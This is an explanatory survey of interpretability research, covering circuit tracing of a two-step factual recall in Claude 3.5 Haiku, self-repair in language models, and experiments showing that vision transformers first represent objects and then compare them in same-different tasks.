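Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined a prompt with an unstated middle step. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas.

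The researchers used the circuit-tracing method from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues' *Circuit Tracing* to study a more interpretable substitute for the model. To build it, they trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that reproduces the outputs of the MLPs using a small number of active features at a time. People named its 30 million features in the same way as those Kim and colleagues found in vision transformers. The researchers then calculated how strongly the features influenced one another on this prompt and grouped related ones by hand. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" features and the features for naming a capital together promote "Austin".

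The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals.

In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the middle step. They first ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which "California" features became active. Then, on the original Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The state features therefore affect which capital the model names, as the two-step account predicts.

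But the graph also contained direct positive connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". The model uses this shortcut alongside the two-step route, and the swap doesn't measure how well the shortcut would work alone. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in almost every prompt they investigated. When they asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, for example, one route to "basketball" depended on his name, and another promoted sports in general because the prompt contained the word "sport". The second route resembles the relation heads in smaller models.

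The Dallas result can be consistent with Csordás and colleagues' finding that Llama does not use deeper layers for questions with more steps. A two-step chain can fit within the depth a model normally uses, and a shortcut can reduce how much the answer depends on that chain. In many of the graphs for Claude, earlier tokens had important features only in the lower layers, while the last token had them at every depth. This matches Csordás and colleagues' evidence that later tokens make little use of what the upper layers compute at earlier tokens.

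Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are a biased sample of successes. The method also takes the original model's attention patterns as given. The Dallas graph therefore shows what information attention moved, but not why a head attended to a particular token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to explain attention patterns as interactions between features.

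When Lindsey and colleagues intervene on features, they hold the features below a chosen layer at fixed values, so any effects on other features below that layer automatically agree with the graph. They therefore give more weight to changes in the model's answers, such as the switch to "Sacramento".

Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied the method to producing a number greater than another, a task whose mechanism is partly known. The company's best transcoder had about 79 features active at a time and reached 59% token accuracy, which Goodfire considers consistent with Ameisen and colleagues' results. Because the transcoder is such an approximate substitute, tests on the original model are essential. Like Kim and colleagues' circuits, Lindsey and colleagues' graphs include uninterpretable error terms.

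### Components that compensate for missing ones

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers from GPT-2 small at once, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which do not normally copy the name to the output, had started to do so. The researchers added the eight most influential of these "backup name movers" to their circuit. Eight of the circuit's 26 heads are therefore included because of what they do after other heads are removed, so the circuit partly describes a damaged model rather than GPT-2 small as it normally runs.

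*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar compensation in factual recall, where removing one attention layer caused another to contribute more. Researchers estimate this self-repair by comparing how much a head directly adds to the correct token's logit with how much the logit falls when they remove the head. If a head adds 2 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5, changes elsewhere in the model have made up the other 1.5.

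*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) made this comparison on a million tokens of ordinary text, which reduces the concern that self-repair occurs only with artificial prompts. In Pythia-1B, other components partly compensated for many heads in the later layers. The measurement used only the 2% of tokens on which each head had the greatest direct effect.

Self-repair may explain part of the robustness that Lad and colleagues found when they deleted whole layers. Path patching avoided this problem when Wang and colleagues first searched for the name movers, because it kept the other heads at their usual values. But it can still miss components that behave the same way on the two inputs being compared.

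Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may have learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Later work left the cause uncertain. *The Hydra Effect* notes that the behaviour seems to waste parameters, since it protects against a kind of damage that never occurs in normal use.

Some components also make the answer less likely in an intact model. GPT-2 small has two "negative name movers" in its last two layers that lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that they limit the loss when the model makes a confident mistake. Claude 3.5 Haiku has late features that become active just before a word such as "Austin" and make that word less likely, and Lad and colleagues' suppression neurons are also most common near the output. In all these cases the last layers seem to adjust an answer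 that earlier layers produced, but Lindsey and colleagues are unsure what role such features play.

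## Vision transformers that represent objects first and compare them afterwards

When GPT-2 small completes a sentence about Mary and John, some of its attention heads detect that one of the names occurs twice. In 2024, Lepori and colleagues studied how ViTs do a similar task with images, deciding whether two objects are the same. They found two stages in some fine-tuned ViTs. In the early layers, which they call the perceptual stage, the patches of each object attend mostly to one another. In the later layers, the relational stage, the model compares the objects. They also changed the models' internal vectors to test whether the answers depend on these stages.

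### The two tasks

In the discrimination task, an image contains two objects, and the model answers "same" if they match in both shape and colour and "different" otherwise. The second task, relational match-to-sample, uses two pairs of objects. One pair is always in the top left corner, and the other can be anywhere else. The model answers "same" if both pairs show the same relation, meaning that both match or neither does, and "different" otherwise. For example, two red stars and two blue circles count as "same", and so do a star with a circle and a cross with a triangle.

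The pair task requires judging each pair and then comparing the two judgments. Many animals, including bees and crows, can tell whether two things are the same, but animals and children under six struggle to match relations.

Lepori and colleagues combined 16 shapes with 16 colours to make 256 objects. They varied each colour slightly from pixel to pixel and redrew the variation for every image, so a model couldn't solve the task by comparing single pixels. Each task had 6,400 training images, half "same" and half "different", and validation and test sets of the same size.

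They also aligned the objects with the patch grid, so that each object fits within one 32-pixel patch or a block of four smaller patches. This let the interventions replace one object's vectors at a time.

Lepori and colleagues compared five pretrained ViTs (CLIP, DINOv2, DINO, a masked autoencoder and a model trained on ImageNet labels) with one that started from random weights. They trained each model separately on each task. Most of the detailed results come from CLIP with 16-pixel patches, whose 12 layers they number from 0 to 11.

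### From attention within objects to attention between them

The first test scores each attention head by the share of attention that an object's patches direct outside the object, excluding attention to the CLS token. Suppose that in one image the patches of a red star direct 80% of their attention to the star, 5% to a blue circle and 15% to the background. The circle's patches direct 70% to the circle and 30% elsewhere. The shares leaving the two objects are 0.2 and 0.3, and the head's score for that image is the larger one, 0.3. The head's overall score is the average over 1,000 images.

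A head that spread its attention evenly over all 196 patches would score 0.98, because each object covers only four of them. A low score therefore means the head strongly favours the object's own patches. It doesn't prove the head is assembling the object, since a head that made every patch attend only to itself would score 0.

In CLIP, low-scoring heads dominated the first half of the network and high-scoring heads the second half. Lepori and colleagues then looked at the head with the most attention of each kind in every layer. Within-object attention peaked at layer 3 in both tasks. Attention between the two objects of a pair peaked at layer 6 in the discrimination task and layer 5 in the pair task. In the pair task, attention between the pairs peaked later. This is the order one would expect if the model first represented the objects, then compared the members of each pair, and finally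 compared the pairs.

The CLIP model with 32-pixel patches had its peaks at the same layers, although each object in its images fills only one patch, so within-object attention in that model can only be a patch attending to itself. The early layers must therefore do something other than join an object's patches, such as working out the shape and colour inside a single patch. The MLPs may do much of this.

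The "relational stage" also includes more than comparison. The score counts attention from an object to the background as attention that leaves the object. This background attention began to rise around layer 4, and after layer 6 it made up nearly all of the attention leaving the objects. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the model uses some background patches as storage, much like register tokens. If so, the objects attend to each other for only a few layers, and most of the model's second half does something else with the result.

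### An older shift from local to global attention

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues had described a similar shift three years earlier, without reference to objects, in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021). They measured the average distance in pixels between a patch and the places it attends to. The lowest layers of their ViTs had both local and global heads, while the highest layers had only global heads. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had also found that attention distance increased with depth in the original ViT.

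This general shift could explain part of CLIP's early peak, because the patches of one object are always neighbours. It doesn't explain as easily why attention goes from one object to the other at layer 5 or 6, since the objects' positions vary from image to image. Lepori and colleagues were able to find this step because they scored heads by object rather than by distance.

Raghu and colleagues also studied ViTs trained for ordinary image classification, comparing the length of the vector each layer receives with the length of what the layer adds to it. In the first half of the network, the layers changed the patches relatively strongly and the CLS token little. In the second half, this was reversed. A ViT can therefore change its behaviour around the middle without being trained to compare objects.

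Yet Raghu and colleagues found that their ViTs looked less divided into stages than convolutional networks did. They measured the similarity between layers with CKA, which Lad and colleagues later applied to language models. ResNets had clear lower and higher stages, while ViTs had a much more uniform pattern. Raghu and colleagues then trained ViTs without the residual connections in one block, so that earlier vectors could not pass straight through it. The layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it. Much of the uniformity therefore came from the residual connections.

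### Swapping one object's colour or shape

Attention patterns show where information could move but not what that information is. To identify it, Lepori and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which extends activation patching to properties spread over many numbers in a vector. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*.

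A small network from that paper illustrates the problem. The network tests whether two inputs are both 1. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its two hidden units mixes both inputs. The units are −0.34 and 0.94 for the inputs 0 and 1, and 0.60 and 1.28 for the inputs 1 and 1. The network outputs yes if the sum of the units is more than 1.8.

Suppose we try to change only the first input from 0 to 1 by copying a value from the second run into the first. If we copy the first unit, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is still no, although both inputs should now count as 1. If we instead undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate and rotate back, the units become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the answer changes to yes. The network therefore represents the first input separately, but along a tilted direction rather than in one unit.

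In a large model nobody knows the right rotation, so the method learns it by gradient descent while the model's own weights stay fixed. For a base vector $h_{\text{base}}$ and a source vector $h_{\text{source}}$ from another run, the altered vector is

$$\hat h = R^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

where $R$ is the rotation and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every coordinate to copy and a 0 for the rest. The copied coordinates make up a subspace, a set of directions within the larger vector. At first, researchers had to choose its size by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced this manual search with a learned mask, and Lepori and colleagues also learned which coordinates to copy.

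To find a subspace for colour, the researchers used pairs of images whose answers they could work out in advance. Suppose the base image contains an orange cross and a brown cross, so the correct answer is "different". The source image's answer is also "different", and one of its objects is brown. If copying the colour subspace from that object makes the model represent the orange cross as brown, its answer should change to "same". Copying the source image's answer wouldn't produce this change. The intervention also has to leave the cross's shape unchanged, or the two objects would still differ.

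For models with four patches per object, Lepori and colleagues made the search harder by shuffling the patches. The bottom-left patch of the source object might supply the colour or shape for the top-right patch of the base object. This works only if each patch carries information about the whole object, which is a strict requirement for shape because a single patch contains only part of the outline. Success suggests that attention within the object has shared the information among its patches by then.

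In CLIP, the swaps worked in the early layers for both properties and both tasks, but from layer 5 on they did no better than chance. As a control, Lepori and colleagues copied from the wrong object in the source image, which changed the answers no more often than chance.

These results show that the answer depends on shape and colour information in the object patches in early layers. The simplest explanation for why swaps fail in later layers is that the model has already made the comparison and no longer uses this information. The boundary between the stages isn't exact, however. In the discrimination task, attention between the objects peaks at layer 6, after the swaps have stopped working, but it rises gradually from earlier layers, so the stages probably overlap. The model may also have copied some object information to background patches, which the intervention leaves unchanged.

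### Comparing invented shapes and colours

A model could learn a separate rule for every colour it encounters, or a general comparison that works for any two colours. To test which, Lepori and colleagues replaced the contents of the colour or shape subspace with vectors that didn't come from any single real object. If the comparison is general, giving two differently coloured objects the same invented colour should change the answer from "different" to "same", and giving two matching objects different invented colours should do the reverse.

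They created the vectors in four ways:

- **Sums** of the vectors from two real objects worked best.
- **Averages** of two such vectors worked less well.
- **Sampled vectors**, with each number drawn separately from its usual range, had limited success.
- **Random vectors** from a standard normal distribution failed.

The interventions that had some success all worked best at layers 2 and 3. Lepori and colleagues call the model's comparison "somewhat abstract". The model evidently doesn't rely on a memorised list of objects, but its comparison doesn't work for arbitrary vectors either.

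In models with four patches per object, sums and averages gave each patch its own vector, whereas the sampled and random methods put the same vector in all four. Four identical vectors might be unusual enough to cause a failure by themselves, but this can't be the main reason, because the version of CLIP with one patch per object gave broadly similar results.

Sampling each number separately also destroys the correlations between the numbers, so a sampled vector can be unlike any the model produces, even if each number in it is typical. A comparison that works for every colour the model can represent might fail on such a vector.

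### A direction for "same" and one for "different"

The pair task provides a more direct test of abstraction, because the model needs an intermediate judgment about each pair. Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer to read this judgment from the vectors of the pair's objects. The probe learns one direction for "same", $d_{\text{same}}$, and one for "different", $d_{\text{diff}}$. To change the judgment about a matching pair, they added the second direction to its vectors:

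$$h' = h + d_{\text{diff}}$$

If the model uses this direction, it should now treat the pair as mismatched and change its final answer. In CLIP, the intervention worked reliably at layer 5, where attention within the pairs also peaks. Adding the direction that already matched a pair's relation had little effect, so the change in the answers didn't come merely from disturbing the vectors.

At deeper layers the intervention mostly stopped working, although the probe could still read the judgment almost perfectly. The experiments on BERT also found information that a probe could read but the model didn't use. Here the likely reason is that the model has already passed the judgment on to another token, and the copy left behind no longer affects the answer.

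The same direction worked for pairs with different shapes and colours. This matters because a model can appear to represent a relation when it only stores the two things being related. In a language model that judged whether one word implies another (as "dog" implies "mammal"), Geiger and colleagues found that the apparent representation of the relation consisted of the two words' identities. But they found that a small network that computed $(w = x) = (y = z)$, which has the same logic as the pair task, represented each equality in a form that could not be broken down into the individual items. CLIP's behaviour at layer 5 resembles that of the small network.

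Together, the interventions are evidence of a causal order. The answer depends on object properties in the early layers, and in the pair task it also depends on a judgment of sameness at layer 5. Lepori and colleagues judged their interventions by the model's final answer, so it is a natural inference, but still an inference, that the judgment depends on the earlier properties. Swapping an object's colour at layer 3 and checking whether the judgment at layer 5 changes with it would test this more directly.

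### Could the search create what it finds?

Distributed alignment search trains its rotation to change the model's answers, so it may find a way to force the answer rather than a property the model normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen. Suppose a vector is (2, 0) for one input and (0, 0) for another. The first coordinate has no effect on later layers. The second could change the answer but is zero for both inputs.

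Neither coordinate would do anything if we swapped it alone. But the search can choose the diagonal direction between them,

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1).$$

The first vector has the value $\sqrt{2}$ along this direction, and the second has 0. Copying the value into the second vector turns (0, 0) into (1, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, a value it had in neither run, and this may change the answer. The subspace would then seem meaningful, when the answer had changed because the copying activated a normally dormant pathway.

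Makelov and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John, in an MLP that contributes very little to the circuit. The effect is especially likely in the units inside an MLP, because the MLP's second matrix compresses them into a much shorter vector, so changes along many directions don't alter the output. It is less likely in the residual stream, which is why Lepori and colleagues searched there.

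Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed the method, dispute the criticism in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that even reasonable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the cases found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the search.

The pattern across layers is some further evidence that the ViT results don't come from dormant pathways. The search was equally flexible at every layer, but it failed from layer 5 on. If it could easily produce the desired answer through dormant pathways, we might expect it to succeed in the later layers too. The control with the wrong source object is less informative here, because the effect of an illusory subspace would also depend on which object supplied the values.

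The restriction to a linear map also matters. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any neural network to any algorithm, so a successful match would not be evidence of how the network works. A rotation is far more restricted, but it can miss information the model stores non-linearly. This may be a small risk in language models, as *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained model storing a causal variable non-linearly. The same may not be true of ViTs.

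Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common interventions, including alignment search, move a model's vectors away from those it normally produces. A simple case shows why. If a model's normal vectors fill a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Alexa Tartaglini, a joint first author of the 2024 ViT study, also co-authored this paper.

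Such a shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can mislead researchers if it activates unusual pathways. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on what the researcher claims. The risk seems moderate for the colour and shape swaps, because the models in the main experiments were trained on all 256 combinations, so the altered object matches one from training. The risk is greater for the invented vectors, which are unnatural by design.

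### Which models have the two stages

The table compares the six models with 14-pixel or 16-pixel patches. Accuracy is measured on new images of the same kind as the training images, and guessing would give 50%. The last column shows whether adding a "same" or "different" direction reliably changed the model's judgment of a pair.

| Pretraining | Images in pretraining (millions) | Discrimination accuracy (%) | Pair task accuracy (%) | Two stages in attention | Direction changes the judgment |
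|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | 99.3 | 98.3 | clear | yes |
| DINOv2 | 142 | 99.5 | 98.2 | clear, but less clean | yes |
| ImageNet labels | 14.2 | 97.5 | 89.3 | loose | much less well |
| DINO | 1.28 | 95.6 | 87.7 | no | much less well |
| Masked autoencoder | 1.28 | 98.0 | 93.4 | no | much less well |
| None | 0 | 80.5 | 50.1 | no | – |

DINOv2 went through the steps of the pair task later than CLIP did. Apart from a spike at layer 0, its attention within objects peaked at layer 3, its attention within pairs at layer 8, and its attention between pairs in the last layer. The order of the steps is therefore more consistent between the two models than the layers at which they occur. In DINO and the masked autoencoder, local and global heads were mixed throughout the network. Swaps of shape and colour also worked less well in the four models other than CLIP and DINOv2.

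The masked autoencoder showed no sign of two stages, yet it scored higher on both tasks than the model trained on ImageNet labels, which did show some sign of them. A ViT can evidently solve these tasks fairly well without two stages. The invented vectors also gave largely similar results across the pretrained models, so a model doesn't seem to need cleanly separated stages to compare objects in a somewhat general way.

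Lepori and colleagues suspect that the amount of pretraining data matters more than the training objective. This fits the table, where the stages become less distinct as the number of images falls. But CLIP and DINOv2 also differ from the other models in how they were trained, and five pretrained models are too few to separate the two explanations.

In a cleaner comparison, Raghu and colleagues found that large ViTs developed local attention heads in their early layers after training on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million labelled images, but not after training on ImageNet alone. Both sets of models were trained to classify images, which suggests that the data caused the difference. The result doesn't show that more data also produces the later comparison between objects. Lepori and colleagues suggest studying the effect of scale by tracking models during training. They also tested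 whether the stages are useful by adding training losses that encourage them.

### Fine-tuning, simple images and missing components

All these results come from models fine-tuned for 200 passes through the training images of a same-different task, so they don't show that CLIP compares objects this way when it matches photographs with captions. But the differences between the pretrained models suggest that fine-tuning builds on something already present. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) supports this, reporting that patch vectors in pretrained ViTs encode whether two patches belong to the same object. Pretraining may therefore teach the model to group patches into objects, and fine-tuning may teach it to use the groups for this comparison.

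The images are also very simple, with a few flat shapes on a white background. To test whether this affected the attention pattern, Lepori and colleagues rendered 1,024 realistic images of objects on a table in a sunlit room, with varied textures, camera angles and partial overlaps, and ran the fine-tuned discrimination models on them without further training. CLIP answered 93.9% correctly, and its attention peaked at the same layers as before. DINOv2 answered only 48% correctly, although its attention also showed two stages, somewhat less clearly. Heads can therefore follow the expected order even when the model doesn't compare the objects correctly, so the attention scores need support from the interventions, which used only the simple, patch-aligned images.

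*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) found a related order in larger models that combine images and text. Early layers group images by their objects, and later layers group them by the relation between those objects. The models and task differ too much from those of the 2024 study for this to count as a replication.

Lepori and colleagues describe what the stages represent and roughly where they occur, but not the full mechanism. They illustrate CLIP's processing with four heads. One in layer 1 attends from left to right within each object, one in layer 5 connects all the patches of an object, one in layer 6 connects the two objects, and one in layer 10 seems to store information in object and background patches. They based these descriptions on attention patterns for a single example image, and did not test the heads with ablation or path patching. The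 descriptions don't identify which heads and MLPs compute the match between two shapes, or how the result reaches the CLS token.

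## Training a vision transformer to follow the two stages

Finding two stages in a ViT that compares objects well doesn't show that the stages help it do so. To test whether they do, Lepori and colleagues trained ViTs from random weights on their two same-different tasks and added losses that push a model towards each stage. (A loss is a number that training reduces, usually a measure of wrong answers.) With these losses, the models learned tasks that they otherwise learned poorly or not at all. But the losses also gave the models information that ordinary training doesn't provide, which complicates the conclusion that the stages themselves helped.

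Lepori and colleagues paired each of the 16 shapes with only two colours during training, so the models saw 32 of the 256 possible objects. One test set used the same 32 objects in new images. Another used the remaining 224 objects, which combined familiar shapes and colours in ways the models had not seen.

### The two added losses

The **disentanglement loss** acts on the vectors at layer 3, counting from zero. One probe predicts an object's shape from one half of each token's vector (384 of its 768 numbers), and another predicts its colour from the other half. Unlike in ordinary probing, training the probes also updates the model's weights, so the model learns to make shape readable from one half and colour from the other. As Lepori and colleagues describe it, the loss doesn't penalise the model for also keeping colour in the shape half.

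The **pipeline loss** rewards one kind of attention at each depth, roughly following the order in CLIP:

- In layers 3 to 5, it rewards attention within each object.
- In layers 6 and 7, it rewards attention between the two objects of a pair.
- In layers 8 and 9, it rewards attention between the two pairs. This part applies only to the pair task.

Before training, Lepori and colleagues picked 4, 6 or 8 heads at random in each of these layers, and the loss applied to those heads throughout. Let $H_\ell$ be the chosen heads in layer $\ell$, and $s_h$ the share of head $h$'s attention that is of the rewarded kind. Over $n$ layers, the loss is

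$$L_{\text{pipeline}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{\ell} \Big( 1 - \frac{1}{|H_\ell|} \sum_{h \in H_\ell} s_h \Big)$$

If four heads in a layer have shares of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, their average is 0.7 and the layer contributes 0.3 to the sum. The loss depends only on where attention goes, not on what the heads copy.

### Accuracy with and without the losses

The table gives the main results. Guessing would give 50%.

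| Task | Added loss | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Accuracy on unseen combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | none | 77.3 | 76.5 | 76.0 |
| Discrimination | disentanglement | 97.3 | 94.6 | 86.1 |
| Discrimination | pipeline | 95.6 | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| Pair task | none | 49.2 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Pair task | disentanglement | 53.9 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Pair task | pipeline | 66.1 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
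| Pair task | both | 95.1 | 94.1 | 77.4 |

On the discrimination task, either loss alone raised test accuracy by about 18 points. Training on more varied objects helped much less. A ViT trained from scratch on all 256 objects reached only 80.5%. The pipeline loss worked better than the disentanglement loss on unseen combinations, even though only the disentanglement loss is meant to separate shape from colour. This may be because each shape came in only two colours in the training set, so a probe could narrow down the colour by recognising the shape.

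The pair task required both losses. The pipeline loss alone raised training accuracy to 66.1% but left test accuracy at chance. A model that memorised about a third of the training images and guessed on the rest would have the same scores. Directing attention to the right objects evidently doesn't help much if the vectors there aren't in a form the model can compare.

Lepori and colleagues also split the pipeline loss into its three parts and tried different combinations on the pair task. The next table shows the results of leaving out one part at a time.

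| Losses in use | Test accuracy (%) | Accuracy on unseen combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement and all three kinds of attention | 91.4 | 77.4 |
| Without disentanglement | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Without attention within objects | 87.7 | 76.5 |
| Without attention between the objects of a pair | 49.9 | 50.5 |
| Without attention between pairs | 83.2 | 68.8 |

The first row should match the 94.1% in the main results but is almost three points lower. The two sets of results also differ by five points for the disentanglement loss alone (49.4% against 54.4%). Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but a fall from about 90% to 50% is too large to dismiss.

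Rewarding attention within objects was almost unnecessary, even though such attention is the defining feature of the perceptual stage. The disentanglement loss may have made this reward redundant, because predicting an object's whole shape from one patch's vector at layer 3 is easier if attention has already brought in information from the object's other three patches. If so, the model still needs an early stage that represents objects, but not a separate reward for the attention pattern that Lepori and colleagues used to identify that stage.

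### Whether a model needs the stages

Lepori and colleagues conclude that a failure at either stage can prevent a model from learning to compare objects, and that the harder task needs both stages intact. The experiments show that training a model to follow the two stages can be enough for it to learn the pair task, at least on familiar objects, but they don't show that a model has to work this way.

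One reason is that the added losses use extra information. In ordinary training, each image comes with a one-bit answer, "same" or "different". The disentanglement loss also uses the shape and colour of every object. It takes five bits to specify one of 32 objects, so the four objects in a pair-task image can supply up to 20 more bits. The pipeline loss uses the location of each object and, in the pair task, which objects belong together. Some of the improvement may come from this extra information rather than from the order of the stages. A useful control would reward the same kinds of attention in the reverse order, but none of the published combinations does this.

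Pretrained models also succeeded without clear stages. DINO and the masked autoencoder did not show the two stages after fine-tuning on all 256 objects, yet after fine-tuning on only 32 they scored about 85% on unseen combinations in the pair task. The model trained from scratch with both losses scored well below that, at 77.4%. Pretraining gave DINO and the masked autoencoder an advantage, but it included no labels for an object's shape, colour or location.

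Training from scratch can also fail for reasons unrelated to stages. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, trained small convolutional networks to compare ten kinds of shapes. With ordinary training, the networks stayed near chance on most of them. The researchers then used the same images for meta-learning, which looks for starting weights $\theta$ that adapt quickly to each kind of shape. If $L_t$ is the loss on kind $t$, it minimises

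$$\sum_t L_t\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_t(\theta)\big),$$

the total loss after one small training step on each kind, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. A network with six convolutional layers now scored almost perfectly. When Gupta and colleagues left one kind of shape out of training and tested the network on it, accuracy was about 95% or higher for seven of the ten kinds.

The network was not a ViT, and it was trained on a few labelled examples before each test. But the architecture and images were the same as before, and the training neither specified where the objects were nor prescribed any stages. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) reports that even simple MLPs can solve a same-different task, and that how much their solutions depend on the particular items varies with how much training changes the networks' internal vectors.

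### Separable properties and unseen combinations

Lepori and colleagues also looked for a link between separable properties and generalisation in models trained without the added losses. They fine-tuned the five pretrained ViTs, and one that started from random weights, on the 32 objects. For each model, they averaged the highest success rate for swapping an object's shape and the highest for swapping its colour. Models with a higher average did better on familiar objects, unseen combinations, and new shapes and colours.

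This is a correlation across six models, or five in the pair task, which excludes the model trained from scratch because it performed at chance. On unseen combinations in the pair task, CLIP scored 98.3% and DINOv2 94.7%, while the other three scored between 84.0% and 85.3%. The larger pretraining datasets of CLIP and DINOv2 could have improved both the swaps and the accuracy.

The two measures also overlap, because some of the images used for the swaps contained combinations that the model had not seen in fine-tuning. A model that handles such combinations badly will tend to do badly on both measures. Lepori and colleagues call the correlation "not extremely surprising".

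Later work gives a clearer reason to expect a link. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) considers models in which an object's vector is the sum of one part for each property, such as

$$h(\text{red star}) = u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{star}}$$

The paper proves that if each property has $n$ possible values, two combinations per value are enough to learn a linear classifier that identifies the properties in all $n(n-2)$ unseen combinations. For 16 shapes and 16 colours, that is 224 combinations, the same number Lepori and colleagues held out. But the proof assumes perfectly additive vectors, and it covers identifying an object's properties rather than comparing two objects.

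The same paper reports that a property can be readable without generalising to new combinations. This may be why accuracy on unseen combinations stayed below 90% with the disentanglement loss, which rewards a model for making shape and colour readable but doesn't require their contributions to be additive.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) goes further and argues that a model can't generalise perfectly to new combinations without a separate linear part for each concept. In experiments in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), a model designed to separate the properties outperformed the others on almost every pair of attributes. All this supports keeping shape and colour separate, but it doesn't require a model to represent objects in early layers and compare them in later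 ones.

### Other ways to train in objects or stages

*Learning Object Focused Attention* (Trivedy, Almalki and Latecki, 2025) also used a loss to keep attention within objects, but in photographs. The loss trains each object patch to attend equally to all patches of the same class and ignore the rest. These targets come from outlines of the objects, which the model needs only during training. The loss improved the recognition of multiple objects in an image, including in images with altered backgrounds.

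Trivedy and colleagues applied their loss to layers that don't match the two stages. In a 12-layer ViT, applying it to the first, middle and last layers scored 89.0 on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, compared with 88.2 for the first and last layers only. They also gave the later layers more weight. The loss therefore pulls attention back inside objects near the end of the network, where the pipeline loss would train the model to compare objects. This may suit a task that only requires naming objects. The target also groups patches by class, so two dogs count as one region, and the loss doesn't train the model to tell them apart.

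The method of Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, needs no outlines. It adds two losses to DINOv2's training, both based on a box placed at random in each image:

1. For the first loss, the student network receives the whole image but uses only the last-layer heads that attend most to the box. It learns to match the teacher's output for a crop of the box.
2. For the second, the student uses the heads that attend most to the area outside the box, and learns to match the teacher's output for the image with the box masked.

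Different heads came to specialise in different parts of the image. When Nozawa and colleagues used the heads' average attention to separate objects from the background, the overlap with the true outlines rose from 63.7% to 67.3% on one dataset and from 58.1% to 60.7% on another. Either loss alone made almost no difference. Classification became slightly worse. Researchers can therefore shape attention without labelling objects, but the heads specialised by location rather than by object. The method also selects heads only in the last layer, so it doesn't train an order of stages.

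A model's training schedule can also change that order without an added loss term. *Growing to See* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) started with four-layer ViTs and repeatedly inserted copies of four existing layers until the models had 24 or 32 layers. Like stochastic depth, this influences what each layer does without specifying it. DINOv3 models grown this way shifted from local to global attention earlier than models trained at full depth from the start. In masked autoencoders, growth instead made attention alternate between global and local, in a pattern that matched the four-layer additions. The pattern persisted through long training at full depth, even as the copied layers' weights became less similar.

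The best grown models generally did better on classification, segmentation and depth estimation, and used 14% to 25% less computation in training. For a 24-layer masked autoencoder, the accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNet rose from 60.3% to 63.6%. A ViT can therefore improve while moving further from a single local-to-global sequence. But Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues didn't separate the effect of the attention pattern from the other effects of growth, and these tasks don't require comparing objects.

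Researchers can also build objects into the input or the architecture. In *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* (2024), Li, Xu and colleagues trained small ViTs from scratch on 400 grid puzzles, with a million examples of each. An ordinary ViT solved 18% of the test examples. Marking the rows and borders of the grid and encoding positions in two dimensions raised this to 66%. Richer position information, including which object each pixel belonged to, raised it to 75%, so most of the improvement came from information about the grid's layout rather than about the objects.

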